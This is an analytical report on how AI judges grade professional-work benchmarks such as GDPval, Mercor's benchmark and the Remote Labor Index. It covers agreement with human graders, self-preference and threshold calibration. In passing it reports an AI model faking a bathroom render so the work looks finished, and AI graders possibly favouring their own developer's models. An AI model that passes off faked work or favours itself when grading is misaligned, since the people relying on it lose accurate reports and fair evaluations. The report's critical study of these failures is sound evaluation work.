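For Mercor's first benchmark, Fennelly and colleagues used three AI judges (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4) and took the majority verdict on each criterion. To check the judges, they had experts mark one model's answers on all 5,818 criteria. The majority verdict matched the experts' marks 89% of the time, ranging from 84.3% in law to 94.5% in consulting.

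That agreement is strong even after correcting for chance. The model met about 60% of the criteria. If the experts passed about the same share, random marking would have produced 52% agreement, and the corrected value is about 0.77. The corrected value for human graders on GDPval was about 0.40. The comparison is loose, because judging whether a memorandum reaches a stated conclusion is much easier than judging which of two memoranda is better.

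Only one expert marked each criterion, and the marks were not reviewed. Some of the 11% disagreement may therefore be the experts' own mistakes, and the data can't show how often two experts would have agreed.

Fennelly and colleagues also tested whether AI judges favour their own output, and found no such self-preference. Gemini scored its own answers 5.4 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored everyone about 6 points higher. Sonnet gave the lowest scores, both to its own answers and to others'. Narrow criteria may leave little room for favouritism, since the judge only has to decide whether a particular statement is true.

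### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI used their automated grader for a harder task, choosing between two complete deliverables. Agreement between the grader, which runs on GPT-5, and human graders was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two humans by the same formula.

The difference of about 5 points is larger than it looks, because random voting would probably produce agreement of 51% to 55%, depending on the mix of wins, ties and losses. Agreement between human graders is therefore only 16 to 20 points above chance, and the automated grader's margin over chance is a quarter to a third smaller.

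These figures also leave out the 12 open tasks that the grader couldn't handle reliably. Three are software development tasks, which it can't handle because it runs only Python. It also handles sounds other than speech poorly and sometimes displays documents in the wrong fonts. A person with an ordinary office computer would have few of these problems.

The automated grader came closest to human levels of agreement when grading models from other companies. It agreed with people less often on OpenAI's own capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that AI models often favour their own responses. This bias is the most likely explanation, but the agreement figures don't prove it, because a grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would also have disagreed with people more often.

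### Why similar agreement can hide a bias

GDPval's formula measures the size of each disagreement but not its direction. A grader that wrongly gives the AI five wins and five losses has the same agreement as one that wrongly gives it ten wins, but only the second changes the score.

Two of Mercor's three judges agreed with the experts at nearly the same rate but gave different average scores. Sonnet agreed with the experts on 88.1% of criteria and Gemini on 87.7%. On answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model whose answers the experts marked, the Sonnet judge's average score was 55.8% and the Gemini judge's was 63.5%. At least one of these averages must be wrong, and the agreement rates don't show which is closer to correct.

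The problem can be worse in pairwise comparisons, because so many are close. Suppose there are 100 AI deliverables and no ties. All human graders prefer the AI's work in 10 cases and the professional's in 30, and they split evenly over the other 60. The AI's win rate among human graders is 40%, and two human graders agree 70% of the time.

Now suppose an automated grader gets all 40 clear cases right but picks the AI in all 60 close ones. It also agrees with a human 70% of the time, because either verdict on a close case matches half the graders, but it gives the AI a win rate of 70%. If it then scores five of the AI's clear losses as wins, its agreement falls to 65% and the win rate rises to 75%. Its agreement is now 5 points below that between humans, the same gap as in GDPval, but the win rate is 35 points too high.

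A real grader is unlikely to lean this far, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's does. The example only shows that an agreement figure puts no useful limit on how biased a grader could be. OpenAI already has all the data it needs to measure the bias directly, by subtracting the human verdict from the automated one for each deliverable and averaging the differences for each model.

### A threshold set on weak work

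The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and compared its pass rates with those of human graders. The judge is an AI agent that opens the AI's and the human's deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted one threshold until the judge's pass rate on four earlier models roughly matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. The team then tested the judge on two newer models.

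| Models | Passed by people | Passed by the judge | Passed only by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% (about 32 of 960) | about 3% | unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 of 240) | 17.9% (43 of 240) | at least 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 of 240) | 18.8% (45 of 240) | at least 25 |

The project counts come from the percentages. They help explain what went wrong.

The judge could match the overall rate on the earlier models without passing the right deliverables. For example, if it had failed 12 of the 32 acceptable ones and passed 12 bad ones, the errors would have cancelled out and its pass rate would have matched exactly.

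In that example, the judge passes 12 of 928 bad deliverables, or 1.3%. People failed GPT-5.5's work on 225 projects. At the same error rate, the judge would have wrongly passed about three of these, but it passed at least 28, or 12%. Even if all its passes on the earlier models had been wrong, its error rate there would have been only about 3.4%, so it was at least three times as likely to pass a bad deliverable from GPT-5.5.

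The reason must be that the bad deliverables had changed. Earlier models often failed in ways any judge can see, such as an empty file or a missing video, which put their work far below the threshold. Newer models more often fail with work that looks finished, and much of it lands above the threshold even though a client would reject it. For example, a judge can catch GPT-5.5's faked bathroom render only by opening the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety points out that operating professional software is among the things AI agents do worst, so the judge shares this weakness with the systems it grades.

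The AI reviewer that checked the newer models' drafts may have added to the problem, because it inspected them in much the same way as the automated judge does. Defects that an AI reviewer can detect were therefore more likely to be fixed before grading than those it can't. The Center doesn't discuss this possibility, but could test it by running the judge on first drafts.

Despite all this, the judge ranked the models well. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The Center names six models in this comparison, so 0.90 means that perhaps one or two neighbouring pairs were in the wrong order. The rankings were similar because the newer models' work had improved in both appearance and substance. But the judge greatly exaggerated the improvement. Human graders passed about twice as many projects by GPT-5.5 as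 by the earlier models on average, while the judge passed more than five times as many.

### A GDPval leaderboard with AI judges

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses GDPval's 220 open tasks but doesn't compare the AI's work with the professionals'. An AI judge receives two unlabelled submissions by different models and decides which better answers the request. The first version had a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version has three, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, but only one of them judges each comparison. Gemini handles all tasks that involve audio or video.

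The result is an Elo rating, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. By the usual Elo formula, a judge that made no random mistakes would prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. The rating doesn't measure how often either model would beat a professional, so it can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate.

Artificial Analysis sensibly hides the models' names, randomises the order of the submissions and uses judges from three developers. Its statistical model also allows for judges that sometimes pick the wrong submission, but it estimates how often they do so from earlier verdicts in the same benchmark. The methodology doesn't describe any comparison between GDPval-AA's verdicts and those of human graders. If all three judges overrated attractive slides, the correction for random mistakes wouldn't remove that error.

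Even a slight self-preference could affect the order at the top. Suppose each judge gave its own developer's models six extra wins in every 100 close comparisons. Averaged over the three judges, those models would gain two wins in 100, or about 14 Elo points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developers have no judge on the panel, are nine and ten points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The margins of error are about ±25 points, so the order of these three is uncertain even without self-preference.

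### People who grade with AI help

An AI can also help a human grader without replacing them. The experiments with an AI critic for code and an AI audit agent for a research paper had encouraging results, but neither covered the spreadsheets, reports and designs that make up most professional deliverables.

The builders of these benchmarks already use AI to help review the tasks. OpenAI's models flagged problems in new GDPval tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues told the experts to treat these flags as suggestions. Mercor's experts got instant feedback from a similar tool. Neither team reports whether this made the reviews more accurate. OpenAI's team and the Center for AI Safety also don't report any test of human graders who had an AI assistant.

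How an AI helps graders probably matters a lot. Artificial Analysis' checker lists made-up statements in legal work with quotations as evidence, and a lawyer could quickly confirm or reject each one by opening the source document. An AI's overall verdict is much harder to check, and could mislead graders as the wrong suggestions misled radiologists. It would be safer for graders to record their own verdict first, then read the AI's list of possible defects and decide whether to change their verdict. The changes would also show how much the list had helped.

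### When people still have to set the level

Automated grading is good enough for many everyday decisions. A developer who wants to compare five versions of a model every week can't spend tens of thousands of dollars on human graders each time. If the automated grader scores all five versions too high by the same amount, the best one still ranks first. The ranking becomes unreliable when the versions differ mainly in something the grader overrates. For example, a grader that gave too much credit for neat pages would have exaggerated the benefit of the prompt that improved GPT-5's formatting.

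A claim about a system's level of performance, such as "this system completes 18% of freelance projects" or "its work is as good as a professional's", needs human verdicts on that system's own work. Neither OpenAI nor the Center for AI Safety treats its own automated grader as a replacement for people.

People may not have to grade everything, though. For GPT-5.5, they could have graded 103 of the 240 deliverables: the 43 that the automated judge passed, the 40 failures closest to the threshold, and a random 20 of the rest. This would have caught all the false passes that people can recognise and most of the acceptable work that the judge narrowly failed, although a sample of 20 could easily miss a few good deliverables that the judge scored very low. The Center would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, because a threshold that suits one generation's failures may be too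 lenient for the next.
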